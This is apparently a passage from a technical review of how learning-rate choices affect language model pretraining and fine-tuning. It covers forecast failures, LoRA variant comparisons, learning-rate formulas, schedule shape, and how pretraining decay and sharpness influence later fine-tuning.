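### A forecast that missed by a factor of four

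*Scaling Laws for Optimal LR and Batch Size*, a 2025 series of blog posts by Lingle, describes a less successful extrapolation. Lingle trained 1,456 models with 46 million to 872 million parameters on 128 million to 1 billion tokens, varying the learning rate and batch size. The fitted formula predicted a best peak learning rate of about 0.0004 for a 4.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens.

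Lingle then trained that model at four peak learning rates between about 0.0001 and 0.001. At every peak except the lowest, the loss began to rise partway through training. The best peak was therefore about 0.0001 or lower, at most a quarter of the forecast.

This was the second failure. Lingle had previously compared an earlier formula with a sweep at the same model size and training length, and the two differed by more than a factor of four. Lingle suspected that the causes included weight decay's dependence on the learning rate, the adjustable scales in the normalization layers, and too coarse a grid of learning rates. The 1,456-run experiment used independent weight decay, QK-layernorm and interpolation between the tested rates, but the forecast was no better. A later attempt with more normalization layers raised the forecast to 0.001. Lingle considered this about ten times too high,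 assuming the best peak learning rate had stayed near 0.0001.

The long extrapolation probably contributed to the error. The test run used about 100 times as many tokens as the longest run behind the formula, and its model was 5 times larger than any of the others. Over that range of tokens, an error of only 0.3 in the data term's exponent would be enough to produce the whole fourfold miss. Bjorck and colleagues tested forecasts over an eightfold increase in tokens, where the same exponent error would change the answer by less than a factor of two. Their formula for large models gives a learning rate of 0.00025 at Lingle's test point, which is closer but still more than double the best peak Lingle found.

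Lingle doesn't give final losses for the four runs, so the effect of the miss on final loss is unknown. The rising loss curves suggest it could be more serious than a small drop in efficiency. Lingle reports in *AdamW or Muon?* that the best AdamW run in the earlier sweep reached a loss of 2.243 nats, but that post doesn't give the losses at other peak learning rates either.

### What a wrong peak costs

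Near the best peak learning rate, loss is roughly quadratic in the logarithm of the learning rate, so small errors in the rate raise loss very little. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), estimates from five learning rates missed the best rate by at most 4.1 percent, and the corresponding error in the estimated lowest loss was about 0.001 nats. On a quadratic curve, a fourfold error raises loss four times as much as a twofold error, and a tenfold error raises it about eleven times as much.

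The table shows how much loss, in nats, a wrong peak learning rate adds. The first row comes from Bjorck and colleagues, and the other two from the 610-million-parameter model in *Straight to Zero*, whose losses appear earlier.

| Model and schedule | Training tokens | Twice the best peak | Half | A quarter | An eighth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million, cosine to a tenth | 100 billion | – | 0.006 | 0.027 | – |
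| 610 million, linear to zero | 12.2 billion | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.019 | 0.062 |
| 610 million, cosine to a tenth | 12.2 billion | 0.014 | 0.008 | 0.044 | 0.117 |

A peak learning rate ten times too low would add about 0.08 nats to the loss of the 610-million-parameter model with linear decay, judging by the runs on either side. According to Kaplan and colleagues' formula relating loss to compute, training at half the best peak takes about 2 percent more compute to reach the same loss. Training at a quarter of the best peak takes about 16 percent more, and at an eighth about 60 percent more.

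Setting the peak learning rate too high can be much worse than setting it too low. With the cosine schedule, a peak four times too high made the run fail completely. With linear decay, doubling the peak worsened the result 17 times as much as halving it, although the true optimum probably lies between the tested values. An engineer who is unsure of the best peak has good reason to choose one slightly below their best estimate.

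The only estimate for a larger model comes from Bjorck and colleagues, who calculate that Llama 1's peak learning rate was 2.6 times too high and that this raised its loss by at most 0.027 nats. These experiments used different data, schedules and training lengths, so they can't show whether the effect of a wrong peak on loss changes with model size.

A wrong peak learning rate can still mislead researchers who compare training methods. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) examines claims that new optimizers are much faster than AdamW. Several of the studies behind those claims had trained AdamW with a learning rate copied from GPT-3. In a presentation of the paper, the researchers showed that raising this rate alone could make AdamW up to twice as fast on a 130-million-parameter model, matching the advantage claimed for the new optimizers.

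## 2024 to 2026: how sensitive fine-tuning of large models is

Copied learning rates have distorted research on fine-tuning too. Much of that research concerns low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which trains far fewer numbers than full fine-tuning does. LoRA freezes each weight matrix W of the pretrained model and adds a trainable correction:

W + γBA

B and A are thin matrices, γ is a fixed multiplier, and the rank is the size of the dimension that B and A share. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, a rank of 128 means training about 1 million numbers instead of 16.8 million. B normally starts at zero and A at random values, so the model is unchanged when fine-tuning begins.

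Researchers have proposed dozens of supposedly better versions of LoRA. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested whether nine of them still beat the original when every method gets a suitable learning rate.

### Nine variants, each with its own learning rate

Lee and colleagues began by checking how 64 earlier papers had set up ordinary LoRA as a baseline. They counted the learning rate as tuned if researchers had tried at least three values, and 46 of the papers did not meet that standard. Researchers tuned the batch size in only two papers, and they tuned both settings and compared ranks in only one. Lee and colleagues describe the 46 as using a fixed learning rate, which is slightly unfair because researchers had tried two in a few of them.

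Some of the reported improvements are very large. The paper introducing a variant called DoRA reported a gain of 37.2 percent on commonsense questions, and the later LoFT paper reported a further 40 percent gain over DoRA.

Five of the nine variants change the starting values of A and B. For example, PiSSA starts from the strongest directions in the pretrained weights, and MiLoRA from the weakest. Three others, including DoRA, change how the correction enters the model. LoFT changes the optimizer so that it behaves more like full fine-tuning.

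Lee and colleagues fine-tuned four open models with 0.6 to 13 billion parameters on mathematics, programming, commonsense questions and instruction following. They tested learning rates spaced by a factor of about 1.8, covering two to four orders of magnitude depending on the experiment. Most runs made one pass over the data, with a 3 percent warmup and a cosine decay.

With Qwen3-0.6B on math, the ten methods' best scores fell within 0.84 percentage points of each other. On the two Llama models, the researchers compared only ordinary LoRA and four variants. The best and worst of these five differed by 0.43 points for Llama-2-7B on math, 1.75 for the same model on programming, and 1.81 for Llama-2-13B on math.

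The table shows how a fixed learning rate could have produced a much larger difference. It gives Llama-2-7B's percentage accuracy on math problems at rank 128 and batch size 128.

| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 22.7 | 29.8 |
| 0.00006 | 27.8 | 33.4 |
| 0.0002 | 32.6 | 35.3 |
| 0.00036 | 34.9 | 35.0 |
| 0.00063 | 35.7 | 31.6 |
| 0.0011 | 0.0 | 27.8 |

A researcher who used a learning rate of 0.00002 for both methods would conclude that PiSSA is 7 points better than LoRA, while one who used 0.00063 would conclude that LoRA is 4 points better. When each method is trained at its own best rate, they differ by 0.35 points.

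This is strong evidence that a comparison at one learning rate can't rank these methods, but weaker evidence that the variants have no advantage. Ordinary LoRA came last of the five in the programming test, trailing by 1.75 points, or almost 5 percent of its score. Letting each method use its better batch size halved that gap to 0.88 points. The Llama results come from single runs, so the remaining gap could be chance. Lee and colleagues also didn't repeat the exact experiments behind the largest published gains. They acknowledge that another variant, LoRA-One, beat LoRA by about 2 percent in a paper that tuned the learning rate thoroughly.

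The batch size mattered less than the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.00002, Gemma-3-1B fine-tuned with PiSSA scored at most 16.1 percent on math across three batch sizes. Tuning the learning rate raised the score to about 20.6 percent at each of them. The best learning rate did depend on the batch size, and for ordinary LoRA it rose from 0.0002 at a batch size of 16 to 0.0011 at 128.

### Curvature as an explanation

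The highest safe learning rate falls as curvature rises, so variants that start in a more sharply curved region should need lower rates. Lee and colleagues measured this curvature in Qwen3-0.6B before any fine-tuning, for one type of weight matrix in every layer. The table compares ordinary LoRA with the five variants that change the starting values.

| Variant | Starting curvature, relative to LoRA | Best learning rate, relative to LoRA |
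|---|---|---|
| Init[AB] | About 2 times | 1/1.8 |
| MiLoRA | About 2 times | 1/3.2 |
| PiSSA | About 10 times | 1/10 |
| OLoRA | Up to 100 times | 1/18 |
| LoRA-GA | Up to 100 times | 1/18 |

The methods fall in roughly the order their starting curvature predicts, and PiSSA fits almost perfectly. But OLoRA and LoRA-GA tolerate learning rates several times higher than strict inverse proportionality to curvature would predict. PiSSA starts with more curvature than LoRA, so it should fail at a lower rate, yet at 0.0011 it still scored 27.8 percent on Llama-2-7B while LoRA scored zero. The curvature probably changes during training, and the measurement leaves out Adam's rescaling of the gradients. Starting curvature seems useful for choosing which rates to search, but it doesn't predict when a run will fail.

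### A formula for the learning rate

*LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 report by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, found that the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. The researchers trained 14 Llama and Qwen models on a collection of instructions and answers, using a range of learning rates, and fitted a formula to the results that gave a ratio of 9.8.

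The company later published a rounded version of the formula in a guide, Thinking Machines' *Supervised Learning Hyperparameters*:

learning rate = 0.00005 × M × (2,000 / H)^P

M is 10 for LoRA and 1 for full fine-tuning. H is the model's width, meaning how many numbers represent each token as it passes through the model. P is 0.781 for Llama models and 0.0775 for Qwen models. A Llama model with a width of 4,096 gets

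0.00005 × 10 × (2,000 / 4,096)^0.781 ≈ 0.00029

for LoRA, and 0.000029 for full fine-tuning. Doubling the width lowers the recommended rate by 42 percent for Llama but only 5 percent for Qwen. A difference that large between two similar model families suggests that width is standing in for something else, such as how each family was pretrained.

According to the guide, the formula's rates gave losses less than 0.5 percent above the best found in exhaustive searches, across different datasets, batch sizes and ranks. Lee and colleagues' results allow an outside check. At rank 32, their LoRA multiplier is the same as Thinking Machines', and for Llama-2-7B, which has a width of 4,096, the formula gives a rate of 0.00029. The closest rate they tested was 0.00036. With a batch size of 16, this rate scored 33.8 percent on math, compared with 34.2 percent at the best rate. With a batch size of 128,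 it scored 32.2 percent, compared with 34.6 percent at a rate of 0.0011. The formula is a good starting point, but it has no term for batch size, and here that left the score up to 7 percent below the best. The schedules also differed. Thinking Machines kept the learning rate constant, whereas a cosine schedule with the same peak averages only about half as much.

The tenfold ratio depends on how LoRA is set up. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, worked out how the best rate should change with width and rank for a simplified version of Adam, then tested their predictions on several models. They considered three common setups:

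| Starting values | Multiplier γ | Predicted effect of rank on the best learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| A random, B zero | 1 | Falls as 1/√rank |
| A random, B zero | 1/rank | None |
| B random, A zero | 1 | None |

With the last setup, LoRA and full fine-tuning had almost the same best learning rate in most of the models, so an engineer could tune LoRA, which takes less compute, and reuse the rate for full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines used the second setup, with an extra constant factor of 32, and found, as expected, that the best rate hardly depended on rank. Lee and colleagues used the first setup. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on math with ordinary LoRA, the best rate fell by a factor of 3.2 as rank rose from 8 to 128, close to the predicted factor of 4.

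Chen and colleagues' analysis implies that in the second setup, the ratio between the best learning rates for LoRA and full fine-tuning should grow with the square root of the width, but Thinking Machines found the same ratio at every width. The company's own theoretical estimate was also wrong, giving a ratio of 64 for a width of 4,096 when the observed ratio was 10. The company says it has no adequate explanation for the difference.

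People who switch from full fine-tuning to LoRA often keep their old learning rate, according to Thinking Machines' *lora primer*. In the Llama-2-7B table above, a LoRA rate ten times too low gives 27.8 percent instead of 35.7. A researcher who made this mistake could easily conclude that LoRA is much worse than it is.

### Schedule shape

All of these experiments varied the learning rate and kept the schedule shape fixed. Lee and colleagues list the schedule and warmup among the settings they didn't test, and the papers they reviewed don't all use the same schedule and warmup. The original experiments with DoRA and MiLoRA, for example, used linear decay instead of cosine decay.

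There is little direct evidence about the shape of the schedule. *Unveiling the Secret Recipe* (Pareja, Nayak and colleagues, 2024), which studied full fine-tuning of models with 3 billion to 7 billion parameters, has the clearest comparison. It compared a constant learning rate with a cosine decay on Granite 7B, an open model from IBM, both at 0.00002 and with batches of 3,840 examples. The MT-Bench scores in the table rate a model's answers in conversations on a scale of up to 10.

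| Schedule | MMLU | MT-Bench | Examples processed before the best MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 52.42% | 6.76 | 2.5 million |
| Cosine | 52.51% | 6.68 | 1.2 million |

Pareja and colleagues conclude that a constant rate is simpler and does no harm. The scores support that, but the cosine run reached the same MMLU score with less than half as many examples, which matters for computing costs. Pareja and colleagues also compared warmups of 0, 25 and 100 steps. The run without warmup did slightly better on MMLU and about the same on MT-Bench, and its loss and gradients were just as stable.

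The same study measured the effect of the learning rate itself in separate runs on Granite 7B. GSM8K is a set of grade-school math problems.

| Learning rate | MMLU | MT-Bench | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 52% | 6.76 | 38% |
| 0.00004 | 52% | 6.64 | 36% |
| 0.00008 | 52% | 6.53 | 37% |
| 0.0001 | 52% | 6.47 | 30% |

Raising the learning rate fivefold lowered the MT-Bench score by 0.29, about four times the difference between the two schedules. It also cut the GSM8K score by a fifth. Neither the higher rate nor the change of schedule affected the MMLU score. So for this model, the learning rate mattered more than the shape of the schedule, as in pretraining.

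Omitting the decay mattered less here than in pretraining. In Bergsma and colleagues' pretraining runs, the best constant schedule ended with a loss 5 percent higher than the best linear decay to zero. The 2020 claim explicitly requires a warmup and a final decay, yet Granite 7B did about as well when fine-tuned without either. If that holds generally, fine-tuning is less sensitive to schedule shape than pretraining is.

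Pareja and colleagues' result on schedules may not hold generally. They compared the schedules using one random seed and a single learning rate, so the peak rate wasn't tuned for each schedule. Their batches were also large, which reduces the benefit of decay, and benchmark scores could hide a difference in loss. The comparison didn't include linear decay. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, recommends constant rates for short fine-tuning runs and a warmup over 3 to 10 percent of the steps, but it reports no experiment to support this.

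LoRA also has a kind of built-in warmup. While B is close to zero, changes to A have almost no effect on the model. As B grows, the same learning rate produces larger changes, so the effective rate rises during training even if the schedule is constant. Thinking Machines found preliminary evidence that the best LoRA rate is about 15 times the full fine-tuning rate for runs under roughly 100 steps, compared with 10 times for longer runs. It believes the short runs need a higher rate because of this warmup.

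### Why fine-tuning might be more sensitive

One proposed reason for this sensitivity is that a short run has little time to recover from a bad learning rate. Adding steps fixed many of the failed BERT runs in 2020, but the evidence for current models is indirect. Lee and colleagues' runs on 100,000 math examples lasted about 6,250 steps with a batch size of 16 and 780 with a batch size of 128. For ordinary LoRA on Qwen3-0.6B at a rank of 8, the learning rates that gave at least 90 percent of the best score covered a 56-fold range in the longer runs and an 18-fold range in the shorter ones. For Llama-2-7B at a rank of 128, the range shrank from 5.6-fold to 3.2-fold. For Gemma-3-1B, it stayed at 3.2-fold. The narrowing fits the proposed explanation, but the batch size changed along with the number of steps, so either could be the cause.

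Those runs used each example only once, so repeated passes over a small dataset can't explain their sensitivity. Lee and colleagues also tried two and three passes, but they report only the best score for each method, not how wide the range of good learning rates was.

Another possibility is that high rates erase what the model learned in pretraining. Pareja and colleagues suggest that low rates work well because they keep the model close to its starting point, but their results only partly support this. If high rates had erased much general knowledge, the MMLU score should have fallen. Instead, it stayed at 52 percent at every rate, above the original model's 48 percent. The falling MT-Bench score could still reflect forgetting, since these runs trained on several types of data in sequence and might have lost skills from the earlier stages.

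*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* provides better evidence about how forgetting happens. In its experiments, LoRA added strong new directions to the weight matrices, while full fine-tuning did not. Shrinking these directions after training restored much of the model's ability to predict text like its pretraining data, with little loss of performance on the new task. This shows a cause of forgetting in LoRA, but it doesn't show that a higher learning rate makes forgetting worse.

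Test scores might also exaggerate the effect of a small change in loss, since each answer counts as either right or wrong. This doesn't seem to happen below the best learning rate, where Llama-2-7B's math score declines gradually as the rate falls. Above the best rate, the score can drop to zero from one tested rate to the next, but scoring doesn't explain these failures. Lee and colleagues found that Gemma-3-1B's answers were repetitive nonsense after training at very high rates. Chen and colleagues, who compared training losses, also found that doubling the best rate could ruin a LoRA run, especially with Qwen2.5-3B and the older model RoBERTa.

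The learning rate with the lowest training loss may not produce the best test scores. In Pareja and colleagues' runs, the lowest learning rate had the highest training loss throughout but the best final scores.

### Fine-tuning and pretraining on one yardstick

One measure of tolerance is the highest learning rate that stays within a given margin of the best result, divided by the lowest that does. The table shows this ratio for Bergsma and colleagues' 610-million-parameter pretraining runs and for the fine-tuning results above. "LoRA" means ordinary LoRA at rank 128, with a batch size of 64 for the first two models and 128 for Llama-2-7B. "At least" means the range reached the edge of the rates tested.

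| Training | Result measured | Within 2 percent of the best | Within 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, linear decay to zero | Loss | At least 8-fold | At least 32-fold |
| Pretraining, cosine to a tenth | Loss | 8-fold | At least 16-fold |
| LoRA, Qwen3-0.6B | Math score | 10-fold | 32-fold |
| LoRA, Gemma-3-1B | Math score | One rate only | 3.2-fold |
| LoRA, Llama-2-7B | Math score | One rate only | 3.2-fold |
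| Full fine-tuning, Granite 7B | MT-Bench | At least 2-fold | At least 5-fold |
| Full fine-tuning, Granite 7B | GSM8K | One rate only | At least 4-fold |

Because a 2 percent change in loss is not equivalent to a 2 percent change in a test score, the table does not establish that fine-tuning is more sensitive, even though it looks that way in most rows. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, a pretraining loss 2 percent above the best means wasting about a third of the compute, and one 10 percent above means wasting about 85 percent, which few engineers would consider close to the best. The 2 percent margin is also smaller than the noise in some of the scores. For Gemma-3-1B, the margin is 0.4 points, while repeated runs at the best learning rate had a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

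The fine-tuned models also differ greatly in how sensitive they are to the learning rate. Qwen3-0.6B tolerates a range of learning rates ten times wider than Gemma-3-1B on the same task with the same recipe. Thinking Machines avoided recent Qwen models in some of its math experiments because their pretraining data had already improved their math. Such a model has less to gain from fine-tuning, so it loses less when the learning rate is too low. On instruction following, Qwen3-0.6B kept at least 94 percent of its best score over a 300-fold range, perhaps because the training barely affected that skill.

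Failed runs can also dominate the sensitivity measure that Wortsman and colleagues used in pretraining. For Llama-2-7B, the average shortfall is 12.4 points across the learning rates in the first table, two rates the table omits, and one higher rate that also failed. Without the two failed rates, the average is 5.8 points.

Comparing losses in both stages would be fairer. Thinking Machines' learning-rate formula stayed within 0.5 percent of the lowest fine-tuning loss without adjusting for the dataset, batch size or rank. In the pretraining runs with linear decay to zero, halving the best peak learning rate raised the loss by about 0.1 percent, and quartering it raised the loss by 0.7 percent. These figures don't suggest that fine-tuning is much more fragile, but they can't settle the question because the guide doesn't report how far the formula's learning rates were from the best ones. Settling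 it would take a fine-tuning experiment that reports the loss at every learning rate, with enough seeds to measure the noise.

The evidence so far shows that the choice of learning rate can reverse comparisons between fine-tuning methods, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning is inherently more sensitive to the learning rate than pretraining. Researchers usually measure fine-tuning by test scores, and in most of the LoRA papers that Lee and colleagues checked, the researchers hadn't tuned the baseline's learning rate. Pretraining can also fail sharply above the best learning rate, as it did with Bergsma and colleagues' cosine schedule.

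Reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own answers and gets a reward for good ones, may be an exception. Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on math problems and found reinforcement learning more sensitive to the learning rate than ordinary fine-tuning. Rates that were too low substantially reduced the final reward instead of just slowing progress, and poorly chosen rates made training take two to four times as long. Thinking Machines found that LoRA had a wider range of good rates than full fine-tuning in its own reinforcement learning experiments, so using LoRA may offset part of that sensitivity.

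## 2025 to 2026: how the pretraining schedule affects later fine-tuning

Developers usually choose a pretraining schedule for its low pretraining loss, then fine-tune the resulting model. Since 2025, several groups have found that the model with the lowest pretraining loss is not always the best one to fine-tune. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, by Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), is the most direct test of schedules. They left out the final decay, which raised the pretraining loss but slightly improved the fine-tuned model.

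### Pretraining at a constant rate

Yano and colleagues pretrained models with 1 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens and models with 8 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. They compared four schedules: cosine, linear, WSD with a decay over the last quarter of the run, and a constant rate after warmup. They ran each of the three schedules with decay twice, ending once at zero and once at a tenth of the peak rate, which gave seven models of each size. They then fine-tuned every model on a public collection of instructions and answers, searching for each model's best fine-tuning rate between 0.0000005 and 0.001.

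They scored the fine-tuned models on three tests. In AlpacaEval, another language model judges whether an answer is better than a reference model's. TruthfulQA consists of questions about common misconceptions, and MMLU is the set of exam-style questions described earlier.

The constant schedule had the highest pretraining loss at both sizes. It ended at 2.431 nats with 1 billion parameters, compared with 2.360 for the best schedule, and at 2.119 with 8 billion, compared with 1.992. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula relating loss to compute, making up those differences would take about 1.8 and 3.4 times as much compute, respectively. After fine-tuning, the constant-rate models had the highest average scores. With 1 billion parameters, the constant-rate model scored 54.4, compared with 54.1 for the best decayed model, and with 8 billion it scored 55.0, compared with 53.9.

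All the schedules had the same peak learning rate, 0.0003. A constant schedule usually does best at a lower peak than schedules with decay, so using the same peak may exaggerate the constant schedule's disadvantage in pretraining loss.

The group repeated the comparison with mid-training (an intermediate stage on a smaller, higher-quality collection of text) and with 2 trillion tokens of pretraining for the smaller model. Each number in the table is the score without any decay minus the best score with decay in at least one stage. Scores are averaged over three tests for runs without mid-training and seven for runs with it.

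| Model and training | Loss before fine-tuning (nats) | Score after fine-tuning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | +0.071 | +0.3 |
| 8 billion | +0.127 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion, with mid-training | +0.062 | +0.8 |
| 8 billion, with mid-training | +0.102 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion, 2 trillion tokens | +0.048 | +0.7 |
| 1 billion, 2 trillion tokens, with mid-training | +0.055 | +1.4 |

### Whether the gains exceed the noise

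Yano and colleagues report a single result for each schedule, and other projects found different amounts of chance variation in fine-tuned scores. In *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?* (2026), repeated fine-tuning of models with 8 and 14 billion parameters gave standard deviations of 0.15 to 0.35 points on MMLU and 0.4 to 0.8 points on math and programming. The variation was much larger in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), where changing only the fine-tuning seed moved the score on a 1,000-question test by about twice the sampling error of ±3.4 points.

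If each of the three tests has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the difference between two models' average scores has a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. A gain of 0.3 points would then be indistinguishable from noise, while a gain of 1.1 would probably be real. If the standard deviation were 3 points per test, none of the gains in the table would be distinguishable from noise. Neither estimate includes the variation from repeating the pretraining with a new seed.

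The constant schedule came first in all six comparisons, against six or seven alternatives each time, and this consistency is better evidence than any single gap. If every schedule were equally good and the comparisons were independent, the constant schedule would win all six about once in 176,000 attempts. The comparisons aren't fully independent, since they share tests and probably some pretraining runs, but chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

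The averages depend on which tests they include. The table gives the scores of three 8-billion-parameter models after mid-training and fine-tuning. The middle column shows the best decayed model, which used WSD in pretraining and then kept the lowered learning rate.

| Test | No decay | Decay in pretraining only | Decay in mid-training only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 64.1 | 69.7 | 68.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 43.4 | 43.9 | 44.8 |
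| MMLU | 42.9 | 49.5 | 44.3 |
| GSM8K (math) | 54.7 | 47.3 | 34.5 |
| DROP (reading) | 36.4 | 29.9 | 32.6 |
| AGIEval (exams) | 40.2 | 36.3 | 40.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 31.2 | 29.0 | 30.9 |
| Average | 44.7 | 43.7 | 42.2 |

On the three tests from the first experiment, the model without decay averages 50.1, while the model with decay only in pretraining averages 54.4. The model without decay leads overall because of its score on GSM8K, a math test. Without that test, all three models average between 43.0 and 43.5, and the model without decay is narrowly last.

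The math result may come more from mid-training than from fine-tuning. A model whose learning rate has fallen to a tenth of its peak enters mid-training at 0.00003 instead of 0.0003, so it probably learns less from the new text. Before fine-tuning, the model whose rate decayed only during pretraining scored 42.4 on GSM8K, while the two models that entered mid-training at the full rate scored 52.8 and 53.9.

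### Sharper regions of the loss surface

Yano and colleagues explain their results by sharpness, or how steeply the loss curves upward around the finished model. They define it as the trace of the Hessian, the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to each parameter. For a one-parameter loss of ½λx², the trace is λ. Calculating billions of second derivatives would take too long, so they estimate the sum from the curvature along random directions.

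Sharpness matters because fine-tuning moves the parameters away from the point that pretraining reached. Watts and colleagues approximate the resulting increase in pretraining loss as

½ × (distance moved)² × (curvature in that direction)

If two models move equally far during fine-tuning, but the loss surface is twice as curved around one of them, that model should lose about twice as much of what it learned in pretraining. This approximation ignores the surface's slope, which should be small after a long pretraining run, and works best for small moves. In Watts and colleagues' tests, it usually overestimated how much the models lost.

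Decaying the learning rate can increase sharpness because training at a lower rate stays stable at higher curvature, so the model can settle in narrow regions that it would have bounced out of at a higher rate. In the river-valley picture, reaching the bottom lowers the loss but leaves the model with steep walls close on either side.

The measurements fit this account. In Yano and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter models, sharpness rose steadily under cosine and linear decay, and rose under WSD once the decay began. The decayed models ended about two to three times as sharp as the constant-rate model. Across the schedules, which covered only seven models, sharpness had a correlation of −0.71 with the score after fine-tuning. A correlation that strong would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time in a sample that small.

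Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, found a similar pattern in published models. They estimated sharpness by adding random noise to the parameters and measuring how much the predictions changed. In two models trained with WSD, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, sharpness stayed flat during the constant phase and rose steeply during the decay. They also took copies of SmolLM3 saved at different points in pretraining and fine-tuned each for 500 steps. Copies saved after the decay began forgot much more than those saved before it.

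Rofin and colleagues tried to confirm that decay causes sharpness by continuing SmolLM3's pretraining for 2,000 steps, once at a constant learning rate and once with a decay to zero over the second half. Sharpness followed nearly the same path in both runs and even fell slightly. They suspect that the run was too short or that switching to different training text disturbed it, and they acknowledge that they haven't shown a causal link.

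Watts and colleagues provide stronger evidence that sharpness itself affects forgetting, because they changed sharpness without changing the schedule. They trained OLMo-2-1B, an open model, with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) during 50 billion tokens of mid-training. SAM calculates each gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher, which steers training toward flatter regions. Before fine-tuning, the SAM model scored slightly lower on general tests than the ordinarily trained model, at 42.9 compared with 43.2. After fine-tuning on two math datasets and one instruction dataset, it had lost 22 to 35 percent less of its general ability than the ordinary model had. SAM did not reduce forgetting when the model was fine-tuned on a music dataset.

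They also varied the schedule in a 60-million-parameter model trained on 192 billion tokens. A WSD decay over 20 percent of the run gave the lowest pretraining loss, but a decay over 5 percent, the shortest they tried, gave the best trade-off between learning to write code and retaining earlier abilities. Higher peak learning rates also improved the trade-off, even when they raised the pretraining loss. The group compared the models across many fine-tuning learning rates, so a poor choice of rate for one model can't explain the differences. However, the model was trained on 3,200 tokens per parameter, far more than is compute-optimal, and the group did not test a schedule without decay.

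### An experiment with the opposite result

Marin's *Experiment 950* found that a pretraining schedule with a higher average learning rate made fine-tuning harder. Marin, an open project that develops language models, had trained an 8-billion-parameter model with WSD, but the model followed instructions badly after fine-tuning with a recipe that worked for Llama 3 and OLMo. To find out why, the project trained three 1.4-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens each. The models finished pretraining with similar losses, and the project then fine-tuned all three with the same recipe.

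| Pretraining schedule | Peak rate | AlpacaEval, mean of four runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WSD | 0.001 | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| Cosine | 0.001 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Cosine | 0.0003 | 1.10 | 0.21 |

The WSD model's score is about 3.5 standard errors below that of the cosine model with the lower peak learning rate, so the difference is probably real, at least for these three pretraining runs. But all the scores are tiny on a scale that goes up to 100. The write-up also calls the WSD schedule "linear" in one place, so its exact shape is unclear.

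Marin attributes the difference to the size of the weights. Training for a long time at a high learning rate produces larger weights, which need larger updates before the model's behavior changes, so a fine-tuning recipe designed for small weights changes the model too little. Raising the fine-tuning learning rate had already fixed many of the problems with the 8-billion-parameter model.

This fits Yano and colleagues' results better than it first appears to. In their first experiment, the constant-rate model with 1 billion parameters did best at a fine-tuning rate of 0.0003, and all six decayed models at 0.0001. With 2 trillion tokens of pretraining, the best rates were 0.0001 for the constant-rate model and 0.00003 for most of the others. Someone who fine-tuned every model at the rate that works best for decayed models could easily conclude that decay helps.

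Sharpness measurements also depend on the size of the weights. In much of a Transformer, normalization cancels out the weights' overall size, so larger weights can produce the same output. Making such weights 1.5 times as large lowers the measured curvature by a factor of 1.5², or 2.25, because a change of a given size is then smaller relative to the weights. Yano and colleagues' two- to threefold difference in sharpness could therefore partly reflect larger weights. Weight size alone wouldn't explain why a model learns a new task with less forgetting, since a higher fine-tuning learning rate would cancel the effect.

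Another possible explanation for the gains is that fine-tuning supplied the decay that pretraining left out. At both model sizes in the first experiment, the best fine-tuning rate for the constant-rate model was 0.0003, the same as its pretraining rate, and the rate then fell to zero during fine-tuning. Apart from a short second warmup, the two stages together resembled a single WSD run that decayed on the fine-tuning data. Some of the benefit may come from moving the decay to the data that matters most for the tests.

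### Longer pretraining and other optimizers

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that longer pretraining, like the choice of schedule, can lower the loss and still make fine-tuning go worse. They fine-tuned saved copies of OLMo-1B to follow instructions, tuning the learning rate for each copy and averaging three runs. The copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3 percent lower on AlpacaEval than the copy pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2 percent lower on several general tests. They didn't see this effect in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

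The later copies of OLMo-1B had also reached a lower point in their learning-rate schedule, so the extra tokens and the decay could each be responsible. Rofin and colleagues emphasize the decay. Springer and colleagues tried to control for it by training 15-million- to 90-million-parameter models on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, with a separate cosine decay to zero for each run. Models trained on more tokens still forgot more when fine-tuned at a given learning rate, so ending at a low rate can't be the whole cause. But a longer cosine schedule also has more steps at low rates, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the two explanations.

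Yano and colleagues' results suggest that avoiding decay doesn't prevent the problem. After pretraining on 350 billion tokens and then fine-tuning, their constant-rate model with 1 billion parameters scored 43.4 on TruthfulQA and 35.9 on MMLU. With 2 trillion pretraining tokens, the scores were 38.7 and 34.5. The runs also differed in batch size and fine-tuning learning rate, and perhaps in data, so this comparison is only suggestive.

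The choice of optimizer can have a similar effect. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, pretrained models of 30 million to 600 million parameters with Muon and AdamW, using WSD for both. Muon always gave the lower pretraining loss. With little pretraining data, it also gave the better trade-off between learning and forgetting, but with enough data AdamW overtook it. For fine-tuning on math, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 tokens per parameter in the smallest model and 10 in the largest, half the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues recommend for pretraining. The reversal remained when they chose the pretraining settings for the best trade-off instead of the lowest loss.

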